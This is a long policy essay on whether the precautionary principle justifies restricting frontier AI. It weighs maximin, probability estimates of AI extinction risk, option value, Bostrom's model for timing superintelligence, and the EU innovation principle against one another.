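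The ban differs most clearly from a precautionary measure in being "permanent." A precautionary measure can last a very long time, but if a legislator refuses in advance to consider new evidence, incomplete evidence is no longer the reason for the measure. The campaigners' statement of October 2025 avoids this problem by setting conditions for lifting the prohibition.

A legislature that wanted a permanent ban would need a different justification. It could argue that people should not create something more capable than themselves even if it were safe, much as the EU prohibited social scoring because it offends human dignity. That argument would rely less on scientific evidence, but also less on the precautionary principle.

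## Can precaution guide decisions about extreme harms with little evidence?

Some advocates of strict AI rules would say that a possibility of extinction should count even without the scientific support EU courts require, because so much is at stake. This is a claim about rational choice rather than law, and philosophers have found several problems with it.

Precaution can guide some decisions about extreme harms when there is little evidence. It works well for measures that have small downsides, can be undone and produce information. It is less useful when a measure would give up large benefits, or when stopping is dangerous as well as going ahead, because people then lack the evidence they need to judge which danger is worse.

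### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle is paralysing. Even on a charitable reading, where the principle applies only to dangers with some minimal scientific plausibility, he says every option carries such dangers, so the principle forbids every option, including not regulating.

Regulation can create danger by taking away a benefit. Very strict testing of new medicines protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients die waiting for good ones. Regulation can also push people towards something worse. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001, when the United States was debating a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had to dig wells with even worse water.

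Sunstein attributes the principle's popularity to psychology. People feel losses more strongly than missed gains, worry more about new dangers than familiar ones, and picture a bad outcome without asking how likely it is. A machine that turns on its makers is much easier to picture than a patient who dies because a drug arrived a year too late. However, Ethics Unwrapped points out that opponents of regulation can also be biased, since the profit from selling an AI product now is more tangible than a distant, hypothetical harm.

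The best reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, in a 2014 book on the precautionary principle. As Lianos explains in *Synthetic futures and competition law*, Steel treats precaution partly as a requirement that decision rules not let scientific uncertainty paralyse decisions. He also wants any measure to be proportionate to how plausible and severe the threat is.

Steel's consistency test is the most direct answer to Sunstein. Regulators must decide how much evidence of harm justifies a measure, and apply the same standard to the harm the measure itself might do. If a mere possibility of harm is enough to ban a drug, then a mere possibility that the ban will kill people is enough to forbid the ban. Regulators must then raise the standard until it supports some measure without also ruling that measure out.

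Requiring a few weeks of independent testing before a model's release would meet this standard. Controlled experiments show that some models can break into computer networks, and nobody has comparable evidence that a few weeks of testing would cause a catastrophe. A ban lasting decades would be less likely to meet it, because there is also decent evidence that AI speeds up medical research.

Steel's reply saves precaution from paralysis, but also brings it close to Sunstein's own recommendation to look at the dangers on all sides. Ethics Unwrapped quotes Sunstein as saying that some of the hardest cases combine significant benefits with a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can specify. Frontier AI is such a case, and if the dangers of acting and of not acting both meet the standard of evidence, consistency alone doesn't settle which should prevail.

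### Do opposite catastrophes cancel out?

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson raised a related problem with what he called the catastrophe principle, under which the possibility that an activity will cause a catastrophe, however improbable, is enough to justify stopping it. This resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs anything they would give up on earth.

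Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle resembles the usual objection to Pascal's wager. One can imagine a God who rewards people who believe only what the evidence supports and punishes those who believe in order to be safe. Similarly, one person can imagine that a new AI model will wipe out humanity, and another can imagine that without the model humanity will fail to stop an engineered plague. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require precaution, society must both ban the model and build it.

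Defenders of precaution reply that a threat must be more than imaginable. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster writes that doom scenarios should be minimally plausible before they justify any measures. He notes that Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement", and that Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to "realistic outcomes". The EU courts similarly reject measures based on hypothetical risk.

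This reply works against Manson's invented examples, because the evidence for two opposite catastrophes is rarely equal. It works less well for AI, because some of the dangers of stopping are realistic too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development could move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, and the machinery needed to enforce a worldwide pause could make governments more totalitarian. Nobody knows how likely these outcomes are either. They don't simply cancel the danger of going ahead, so someone has to compare the two.

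### When is it rational to plan for the worst?

**Maximin** is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used alone, it often leads to foolish choices. Suppose a farmer can plant one crop that will earn between 3 and 100 units, or another that will earn between 4 and 5. A farmer who follows maximin plants the second crop, and may give up more than 90 units to raise the guaranteed minimum from 3 to 4.

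The political philosopher John Rawls therefore thought maximin was reasonable only in special circumstances. In 2006 Gardiner used Rawls's conditions to build a version of the precautionary principle, and added the requirement of realism. Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call his paper seminal and report that a special principle for catastrophes is gaining support, although many writers doubt that one precautionary principle could cover everything. Gardiner's conditions are:

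- **No reliable probabilities.** Decision-makers can't say how likely the outcomes are, or have good reason to distrust the figures they have.
- **Little to gain.** They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- **An unacceptable worst case.** The other options could have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- **Realistic threats.** The outcomes they are considering could really happen.

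Frontier AI meets the condition about probabilities fairly easily, at least for loss of control and extinction. It also meets the condition about the worst case, since hardly anyone would accept extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Experts disagree about whether these threats, especially extinction, are realistic.

The condition that the forgone gains matter little is the hardest to meet. A rich society that gives up one pesticide loses little, but the potential gains from advanced AI include cures for diseases that kill millions of people, which are hard to dismiss as minor. If the choice is between developing superintelligence and never developing it, the condition fails unless the promised benefits are illusory or people could get most of them from weaker systems.

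Most proposals, though, are much milder than a permanent ban. A developer that tests a model for six weeks before release delays its benefits by six weeks, which most people would hardly notice. A year's delay would sacrifice more, but most of the benefits would still arrive. So Gardiner's conditions could support testing, and perhaps a short pause, without supporting a permanent ban.

The answer also depends on who is choosing. Bostrom observes that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a risky technology and more to gain from its success. A healthy thirty-year-old in a rich country might reasonably think life is already good enough. Gardiner's condition concerns what the decision-makers care about, and a government decides for both groups.

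Gardiner's argument also depends on the cautious option guaranteeing a minimally acceptable outcome. A pause in AI development would not guarantee one if other countries ignored it, or if an engineered plague broke out that better AI could have stopped.

#### Can one rule capture precaution?

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes precaution, very roughly, as advice to concentrate on avoiding catastrophes even if substantial benefits are possible. This rule is broader than Gardiner's, which applies only when people don't much want the benefits.

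In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that two plausible formulations of the principle are difficult to reconcile with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. This makes the broader rule hard to follow, because people make such trade-offs all the time. International air travel slightly raises the chance of a terrible pandemic, but governments still let people fly abroad on holiday, which nobody could justify if avoiding catastrophe always came first.

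Gardiner's version avoids this result because his rule doesn't apply to holidaymakers, who care about their holidays. But the rule also gives no guidance in the cases where people most want it, when both the danger and the benefit are large.

*There is no core to precaution* goes further and argues that no single decision rule captures what careful people do. It takes its examples from navigation, where precaution consists of many different practices. A captain might slow down in fog, post a lookout and keep well away from rocks without calculating a worst case. EU law is closer to this account than to maximin, since it mainly prescribes steps such as assessment and review.

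### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Regulators need a rule for deciding without probabilities only if experts can't estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that they can't. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

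Insurers can estimate risks from past cases, but there are no similar events from which to estimate the probability of human extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid will hit the Earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI and the institutions that govern it will develop.

With little evidence available, estimates of extreme harm from AI rest on judgement, and they vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of these experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Among "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, the median was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds, despite spending months trying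 to persuade one another.

Later figures have not narrowed the range. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that estimates in a large survey of AI researchers ran from 0 to 100 per cent. The study also put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models learned from much of the same text and may be repeating the most commonly published figures.

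Track records can't identify the best forecasters either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a figure below 1 per cent. That forecaster would badly exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger, but a common scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that a forecaster's hunch is such a belief. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible.

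*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, recommends **resilience**, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm wherever it comes from. Examples include early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), by the same authors, accepts that precaution is sometimes warranted but calls for a stronger justification for it. It argues that restricting the most capable models would probably gain no more than a few months, because open-weight models follow so closely.

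#### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends using probabilities for extreme harms with little evidence, including in policy. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting platform, so she has an interest in their use, but there is a good argument for her position. A government that refuses to name a probability still has to decide, and if it leaves a dangerous technology unregulated, it is acting as if the danger were small. Stating a probability at least lets others see and challenge that assumption.

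New results also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's view that anyone who trusted the tournament's figures at all should trust the superforecasters, whose estimates were lower. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by the organisers at the Forecasting Research Institute, checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so, as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. These results remove a reason for preferring the lower estimates of extinction risk, but they don't show that the experts' higher ones are right, because predicting test scores is very different from predicting extinction.

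A deeper problem is that the case against restriction also relies on unreliable forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a forecast about events without precedent. They would reply that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but the precautionary principle is meant as a challenge to it when the harm would be grave. A policy that works across a range of estimates should also be good enough if the danger turns out to be high, and incident reports would be of little use if the first incident were an AI takeover.

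Their confidence in resilience also depends on their view of AI. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, disputes several parts of that view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it adequately without giving it the right goals.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about probabilities, they have shown that AI meets Gardiner's first condition. Their argument is very effective against an advocate who justifies a ban by citing a 10 per cent chance of doom, but less so against one who says society should be careful because nobody knows the chance.

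### A year's delay in numbers

A government needs to know how much a measure would reduce the probability of catastrophe more than it needs to know the overall probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance.

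Suppose that delaying a new generation of AI by a year would cause a loss of 1 unit, through delayed medicines and lost output, and that a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000. The **expected value** of the delay is the loss from the catastrophe multiplied by the reduction in its probability, minus the loss from waiting. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1 per cent of 1,000 is 1. If estimates of the reduction range from 0.001 to 1 percentage point, they fall on both sides of that threshold.

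| Cut in probability (percentage points) | Expected harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | +9 |

At the bottom of the range, the benefits of delay are a tiny fraction of its cost, and at the top they far exceed it, so expected value can't settle whether to delay. Averaging doesn't help, because the answer depends on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of the two extremes is about 0.5 points, which favours delay. But the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, and many forecasters would use the geometric mean in such a case, which is about 0.03 points and counts against delay.

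Maximin seems to help when evidence is scarce because it ignores probabilities. If the delay removed the danger completely, the worst outcome would be a loss of 1 with the delay and 1,000 without it. Someone following maximin would therefore delay even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. The choice can change if delay could also cause a catastrophe, such as a war over who controls the technology. Maximin then favours the option whose worst outcome is even slightly less bad, however much more likely that outcome is.

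A real delay would probably make the catastrophe less likely without ruling it out. The worst outcome would then be a loss of 1,001 with the delay and 1,000 without it, so strict maximin favours going ahead. An advocate of delay needs a different rule, such as making catastrophe as unlikely as possible. That rule favours delay however little it reduces the risk, but it gives avoiding catastrophe the kind of absolute priority that Stefánsson found hard to reconcile with ordinary life.

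*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two milder ways to be cautious. **Risk-avoidant** people give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities. In Sunstein's example, most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble costs slightly less on average. A risk-avoidant society might count the catastrophe as 3,000 units instead of 1,000. Delay would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk by at least about 0.03 points, which still leaves much of the range in dispute.

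People who are **ambiguity-averse** decide as if the unknown probabilities were unfavourable. Whether this favours delay depends on what is unknown. Suppose everyone agrees that a year of safety work would remove a tenth of the risk, but estimates of the risk range from 0.01 to 10 per cent. An ambiguity-averse person assumes 10 per cent, so the delay cuts the risk by one percentage point and is well worthwhile. But if everyone agrees that the risk is 10 per cent and nobody knows whether a delay would reduce it, the same person assumes that it would help very little, and goes ahead. Advocates of a pause therefore have to show that it would work, even to people who already fear AI.

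### The value of keeping options open

Another argument for waiting does not depend on risk aversion. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to go ahead with irreversible development of a natural area. They showed that if better information is expected, waiting has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. Economists call this **option value**.

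Suppose a company is about to publish an open-weight model, which it could never recall. The model is equally likely to prove useful, for a gain of 10 units, or dangerous, for a loss of 8. Publishing it now has an expected value of 1 (half of 10 minus half of 8), so the company seems to have a reason to publish.

But suppose a year of tests would show which kind of model it is, and waiting would lose the company 1 unit. The company would then publish only if the model was useful. It would gain 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, so the expected value of waiting is 5 minus 1, or 4. Waiting is better, even though the company doesn't care about worst cases.

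This is probably the best philosophical support for testing before release, but it rests on several assumptions:

- **The wait must produce information.** If the tests showed nothing, waiting would be worth 0 and the company should publish.
- **Publication must be irreversible.** Otherwise the company might learn more by releasing the model to a few users.
- **The company must control the outcome.** If a rival published an equally dangerous model in the meantime, the wait would have prevented nothing.
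- **Someone must act on the results.** Bostrom makes this point about safety tests, whose value depends on whether decision-makers let the results affect deployment.

The assumption about information is the most contested. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can learn little about AI's dangers before anyone uses it. They agree with the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens that approaches that try to identify harm in advance are poorly suited to AI. If they are right, people would learn more from cautious early use than from a pause. But this argument fails for irreversible harms, because people would learn about them too late.

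Waiting can also be irreversible, because a patient who dies during the year of tests can no longer be cured. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore favours waiting only if going ahead closes off more than waiting does.

### What would delay cost?

Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, now argues that those losses from waiting are enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a patient with serious heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a risky operation, and he rejects the comparison of AI development with Russian roulette.

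His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 years if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

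That figure depends heavily on how many years superintelligence is assumed to add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the same calculation would give a limit of 33 per cent. The model also gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as for a certainty that 97 per cent of people die. Bostrom himself notes that one can read the risk as the expected share of the population killed. Few people would agree to kill 97 per cent of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries, which suggests that adding up years of life leaves out something important.

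Governments are more likely to face a choice between sooner and later than between now and never. Bostrom's second model allows for this by letting safety research reduce the danger over time. The best waiting time in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)),

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, the model favours launching at once. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With an initial risk of 5 per cent, the formula then favours an immediate launch. At 20 per cent it gives a wait of about eight months, and at 50 per cent about nine years.

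In this model, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by at least roughly 2 percentage points, compared with 0.1 in the example above. The threshold is high partly because Bostrom uses a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, or about 200 million deaths in the first year. In fact, about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the population. Using that rate would lower the threshold for a short delay to about 0.7 points.

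#### Replies to Bostrom

The most important reply is that Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are alive now. In the preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse the question from a perspective that includes future generations, but set that aside. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count, very long delays can be best when they make extinction less likely, because a delay of some decades is trivial compared with the loss of every future generation.

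People alive today also care about more than how long they live. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic noted that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and to live in a world they understand. Someone replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours haste. This addresses the point about children but not the wish for humanity to continue.

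The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusion is milder. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he summarizes its practical implications as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He means that developers should move quickly until they can build a superintelligent system, then pause for some months or a few years before they deploy it widely. The pause has option value because he expects safety research to progress fastest at that stage, when researchers can study the system they are worried about.

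The weakness of a late pause is that it assumes developers will recognise the moment, can keep the system contained while they study it, and will have time to do so despite competition. Bostrom himself observes that the leading developers are only months apart. A government that wanted the option of a late pause would have to prepare in advance, for example by setting up inspections of the largest data centres.

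In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a much longer delay, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It would postpone superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from laboratories and spreading power across more companies and countries. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 620 million people would die during the extra ten years at present death rates. If a successful superintelligence would have saved them all, the delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 7 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. Someone who puts the risk at 30 per cent and thinks ten years of research would halve it should therefore support the proposal, while someone who puts it at 2 per cent should oppose it, unless they also count the generations who would never be born after a catastrophe.

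## What do supporters of an innovation principle reply?

Bostrom measures the harm of delay in lives that superintelligence might save. Supporters of an **innovation principle**, who are concerned with more everyday losses, say that regulators pay much more attention to the damage a new product might do than to what people lose without it. They therefore want EU law-makers to weigh a measure's effect on innovation whenever they consider precautionary rules.

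This mild form of the proposal is hard to object to, but it adds little to EU law, which already requires officials to examine the drawbacks of precaution. Some American writers on AI defend a much stronger version, under which companies may develop and sell a technology unless someone shows that it will cause serious harm.

### From a letter to a toolbox

The phrase "innovation principle" comes from industry. In 2013 the European Risk Forum, an association of large companies, sent an open letter to the presidents of the three main EU institutions. According to the OECD, the letter asked that the impact on innovation "should be assessed and addressed" whenever the institutions considered a policy or rule. A second letter followed in 2014, according to *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle*, a study for the European Commission by Renda, Dell'Aquila and colleagues (2026).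 The chief executives behind the letters complained that precaution too often prevailed over innovation.

The word "addressed" is ambiguous, because an official could address an impact by mentioning it in a report or by removing it. A legislator who had to remove every negative effect on innovation could hardly restrict any product.

The Commission chose the milder reading. It published a staff paper on regulation and investment in 2015, national ministers backed the principle in May 2016, and the Commission then added it to its Better Regulation Toolbox, the instructions that officials use when they prepare legislation. The relevant page, now called Tool #22, is mostly a list of questions for officials, such as whether a rule would lock in today's technology, whether it would hit start-ups harder than large firms, and whether a trial period could achieve the same aim. The Commission also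 offers "innovation deals", in which companies that think an EU rule is blocking their product can ask for the rule to be clarified or changed.

Renda and colleagues argue that the Commission followed academic research more than it followed the chief executives. Economists and lawyers had found that strict rules can push companies to innovate if they are well timed and well designed. On this account, the result was advice to officials on writing better rules rather than the wave of deregulation that industry had wanted.

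In 2018 the Commission mentioned the innovation principle in its proposal for Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and several campaign groups tried to get the reference removed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels organisation that investigates lobbying, argued that the chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel industries had promoted the principle as a way around EU safety rules. That history doesn't make the principle wrong or the forgone benefits less real, but it is a good reason to ask exactly what "addressed" means before anyone writes the principle into law.

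### What is its legal status?

The EU treaties mention innovation but not an innovation principle, which the OECD says has "no legal anchoring". Article 173 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, for instance, lets the EU support member states' efforts to make industry more innovative, but it doesn't set a condition that every other law has to meet. A few laws refer to the principle by name. Renda and colleagues give the example of the Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024, which calls on authorities to apply the principle to policies on clean-technology manufacturing.

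The difference matters in court, because Sweden relied on precaution to have the approval of paraquat annulled, whereas a company has no comparable right to have a law annulled because the Commission ignored Tool #22. But a company can rely on proportionality, as BASF did in the fipronil case, so supporters of the innovation principle already have much of what they want, at least against the Commission.

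Article 191(3) and the Commission's guidance of 2000 also require officials to consider costs, including the loss of products that nobody develops because of a rule. The innovation principle can still be a useful reminder of this loss, which is easy to miss. While patients who suffer side effects can complain to a regulator, nobody knows who would have taken a drug that no company invented.

According to the OECD's summary, the legal scholars Kathleen Garnett, Geert Van Calster and Leonie Reins argued in 2018 that the innovation principle might conflict with the precautionary principle if it became part of EU law. They thought a qualified version would be compatible with precaution, as long as it encouraged reasonable risk-taking and also recognised the need to act responsibly. That seems right, but such a version would give a company few arguments that proportionality doesn't already provide.

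#### Do officials use it?

The innovation principle is hardly ever invoked by name. In 2019 Felice Simonelli and Andrea Renda of CEPS, a Brussels think tank, studied it for the European Commission. They found that the principle had no clear legal basis or agreed definition, that many officials were unaware of it, and that few had the skills to estimate effects on research and innovation.

The 2026 study, which Renda wrote with other co-authors, covers 219 impact assessments from 2020 to 2025. In these reports, the Commission compares the likely effects of different versions of a law. Almost none referred to Tool #22 or to the innovation principle. Only 40, or 18 per cent, explicitly assessed effects on research and innovation, compared with 35 per cent in an official count for 2017 and 2018. The tool isn't mandatory, so officials face no consequences for skipping it.

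These figures don't show that the Commission has stopped caring about innovation. Since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, it has discussed innovation mainly in terms of competitiveness, and its officials have had a separate "competitiveness check" since 2023. Renda and colleagues complain that this check has largely absorbed the innovation principle, even though new technology also serves aims other than competitiveness, such as security and sustainability. They are not fully independent, since the Commission paid for both studies and Renda discloses that he also led the outside study behind the AI Act's impact assessment.

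### The case against precaution for AI

The American case is more combative. In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, called for policy based on hope instead of fear. The economist Kim Kaivanto, in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, quotes them as saying that speculative concerns "should not hold back concrete benefits".

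Castro and McLaughlin drew on Adam Thierer, who popularised the term **permissionless innovation**. Under this approach, experiments with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default", unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. People deal with any other problems as they arise. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) presents a choice between a red light and a green light, with many hybrid approaches in between.

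The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence, because whoever bears it then loses. The Wingspread Statement placed it on the company, and Thierer places it on the regulator. His rule therefore reverses the strong version of the precautionary principle and has the corresponding weakness. If nobody has studied a product, requiring proof of safety can keep it off the market even if it is harmless, and requiring a compelling case of harm can allow it even if it is dangerous.

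The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, argues in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) that regulators developed their methods of managing risk for older AI systems, whose uses and failures they could list in advance. Nobody can list what people will do with a large language model. A later AEI paper, Howell's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), concludes that these methods can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

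AEI treats uncertainty as a reason against precaution, though EU law justifies precaution on that very ground. Part of the disagreement is about words, since AEI uses "precautionary" for risk management that assumes known dangers, which European lawyers would call prevention. But AEI makes a good practical point that a developer working through a fixed checklist can miss a danger that isn't on it, and the public may then feel safer than it is. This supports open-ended testing and incident reports more than it supports leaving models unregulated.

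These writers run together several claims that need different evidence.

#### Precaution loses benefits

Almost any restriction makes people lose some benefits, so the dispute is about how much they lose. The OECD imagines a regulator with modern scientific knowledge deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. Knowing about global warming, the regulator might well refuse, and people would miss the escape from scarcity that industry made possible. But the regulator could instead approve the engine, starting with small trials and reviewing the effects regularly. The OECD concludes that precaution should mostly be about how to introduce a technology, not whether to.

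Most current proposals for frontier AI are of this kind, and a short delay for testing does not mean losing a technology. Castro and McLaughlin's complaint is much stronger against a permanent ban on superintelligence. The word "speculative" also needs care, because the evidence on cyberattacks comes from experiments, while many of the promised benefits, such as cures for ageing, are forecasts.

Some evidence also suggests that precaution can help innovators. The European Political Strategy Centre, then the Commission's in-house think tank, argued in 2016 that precaution is especially useful early on, when nobody can rule out a danger, because it gives regulators a procedure other than saying no. Andy Stirling, a scholar of science policy, says that precaution is about "steering innovation, not blocking it". Precaution should work that way, but for a company whose product is banned, the effect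 may be the same. Historical studies would have to establish how often such bans have turned out to be false alarms.

The European Environment Agency points out that when technology changes quickly, evidence of harm often arrives after the maker has altered the product, and the maker can then claim that the new version is safe. This applies unusually well to AI and makes the evidence dilemma worse, because even clear evidence may concern a model that its developer has already replaced.

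#### It favours incumbents and foreign rivals

A required safety report costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so it takes a bigger share of the small company's revenue. The Commission accepted in its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act that compliance could fall hardest on smaller firms and might lead some developers to relocate. It proposed cheaper assessments and other help. But according to Renda and colleagues, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, objected that the Commission had not shown that European innovators and newcomers could bear the costs and still compete.

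For frontier models the complaint about process is even stronger. The Commission's original proposal had no rules on general-purpose models, so its 2021 assessment did not cover the costs of such rules. *Afton* suggests that this doesn't make the rules unlawful, because the legislature may go beyond the Commission's analysis. Still, someone who believes that precaution requires comparing costs and benefits should be uncomfortable that the EU adopted its most precautionary AI rules without doing so.

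The effect on competition is less clear. The compute threshold exempts most start-ups, and the duties also apply to American and Chinese developers that sell in the EU. But a growing European company may face what Renda and colleagues call a "scale-up cliff", a point at which growth suddenly brings new obligations. The compute threshold is such a point. An American developer can also launch at home first and bring its model to Europe later, while a European developer that launched in America first would give up its home market.

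Supporters of lighter rules often cite Europe's weak record in new technology. In *EU Innovation Act*, Wolf points to patent data showing that the EU has lost ground, especially in radical innovations. He also finds barriers at every stage of the innovation process, so regulation is at most part of the explanation. European AI companies trailed their American rivals well before the AI Act began to apply.

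#### Existing law is enough

AEI wants regulators to write rules for particular applications instead of general rules for AI. This is sensible for most uses of AI. Hospital regulators can recognize a bad diagnosis, and banking regulators an unfair loan. Both can apply existing law, and courts can award damages when something goes wrong.

The AI Act was closer to this approach than its critics sometimes suggest. The Commission expected high-risk applications to make up at most a tenth of the market, and it let the developers of many such applications check their own compliance. AEI's description of a "rigorous testing and approval process" for high-risk systems is therefore too strong. The paper also counts a proposed AI Liability Directive among the burdens on developers, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

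Rules for each use work less well for frontier models, because some of the worst dangers aren't tied to a particular use. If a general-purpose model helped someone make a dangerous virus, no medical or financial regulator would be supervising the conversation, and the person misusing the model would not have applied for a licence. Damages are a weak deterrent if the harm is larger than the developer's entire value, because the developer can't pay more than it has. Howell's argument about learning works only for harms that society can reverse.

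### Can both principles be right?

Kaivanto uses a mathematical model to argue that the weak versions of the precautionary and innovation principles are compatible. The model uses signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed to study decisions based on unreliable signals, such as whether a dot on a radar screen is an aircraft.

A regulator has to decide whether to stop a new technology. A scientific test gives the technology a score, and harmful technologies tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the scores overlap. The regulator sets a threshold and stops anything that scores above it. The regulator can make two kinds of error, stopping something harmless (a *false alarm*), which deprives people of its benefits, or letting something dangerous through (a *missed harm*). Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms and fewer missed harms.

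The best threshold is the one with the lowest expected cost. It depends on the quality of the test, *d*, which is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless technologies, measured in standard deviations. It also depends on a ratio that combines probabilities with costs:

*R* = (probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed harm)

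If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold is

*t* = *d*/2 + ln(*R*)/*d*,

counted in standard deviations above the average harmless score.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI product is harmful, and missing the harm would be 900 times as bad as a false alarm. Then *R* is 9 divided by 900, or 0.01. With a poor test (*d* = 1), the threshold is about −4.1, and a harmless product has only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of scoring low enough to pass. The regulator might as well stop the product without waiting for the test. Kaivanto identifies this with the weak version of the precautionary principle.

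If the costs are lopsided the other way, the threshold is so high that almost any product passes, and the regulator should allow it without waiting. This is his weak innovation principle. Between the two extremes, the test result matters, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

| Cost of a missed harm, relative to a false alarm | Quality of test (*d*) | Harmless product passes | Harmful product passes | Best policy |
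|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times | 1 | 0.002% | Almost never | Stop now |
| 9 times | 1 | 69% | 31% | Let the test decide |
| 0.09 times | 1 | Almost always | 99.998% | Allow now |
| 900 times | 4 | 80% | 0.08% | Let the test decide |

The last row has the same stakes as the first but a much better test, and most harmless products now get through. Better science can therefore let regulators replace a ban with a test, so people on both sides have a reason to pay for evaluations. The model also helps explain why the debate is so polarised. For people who think the tests are worthless, *d* is zero, and even a slight difference in expected losses leads them to favour stopping everything or allowing everything.

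#### What the model assumes

Kaivanto assumes that every loss is finite and that people can compare losses. This rules out the strong versions of both principles, whose supporters in effect treat one kind of error as infinitely bad. The model doesn't work for someone who would reject any risk to human survival, whatever the economic gain, or for someone who regards the freedom to innovate as absolute. Kaivanto also requires regulators to assess a specific measure, since a six-week delay and a permanent ban do very different amounts of harm if the alarm is false. Any new danger that the measure creates counts against it. If several measures qualify, regulators use cost-benefit analysis to choose the best.

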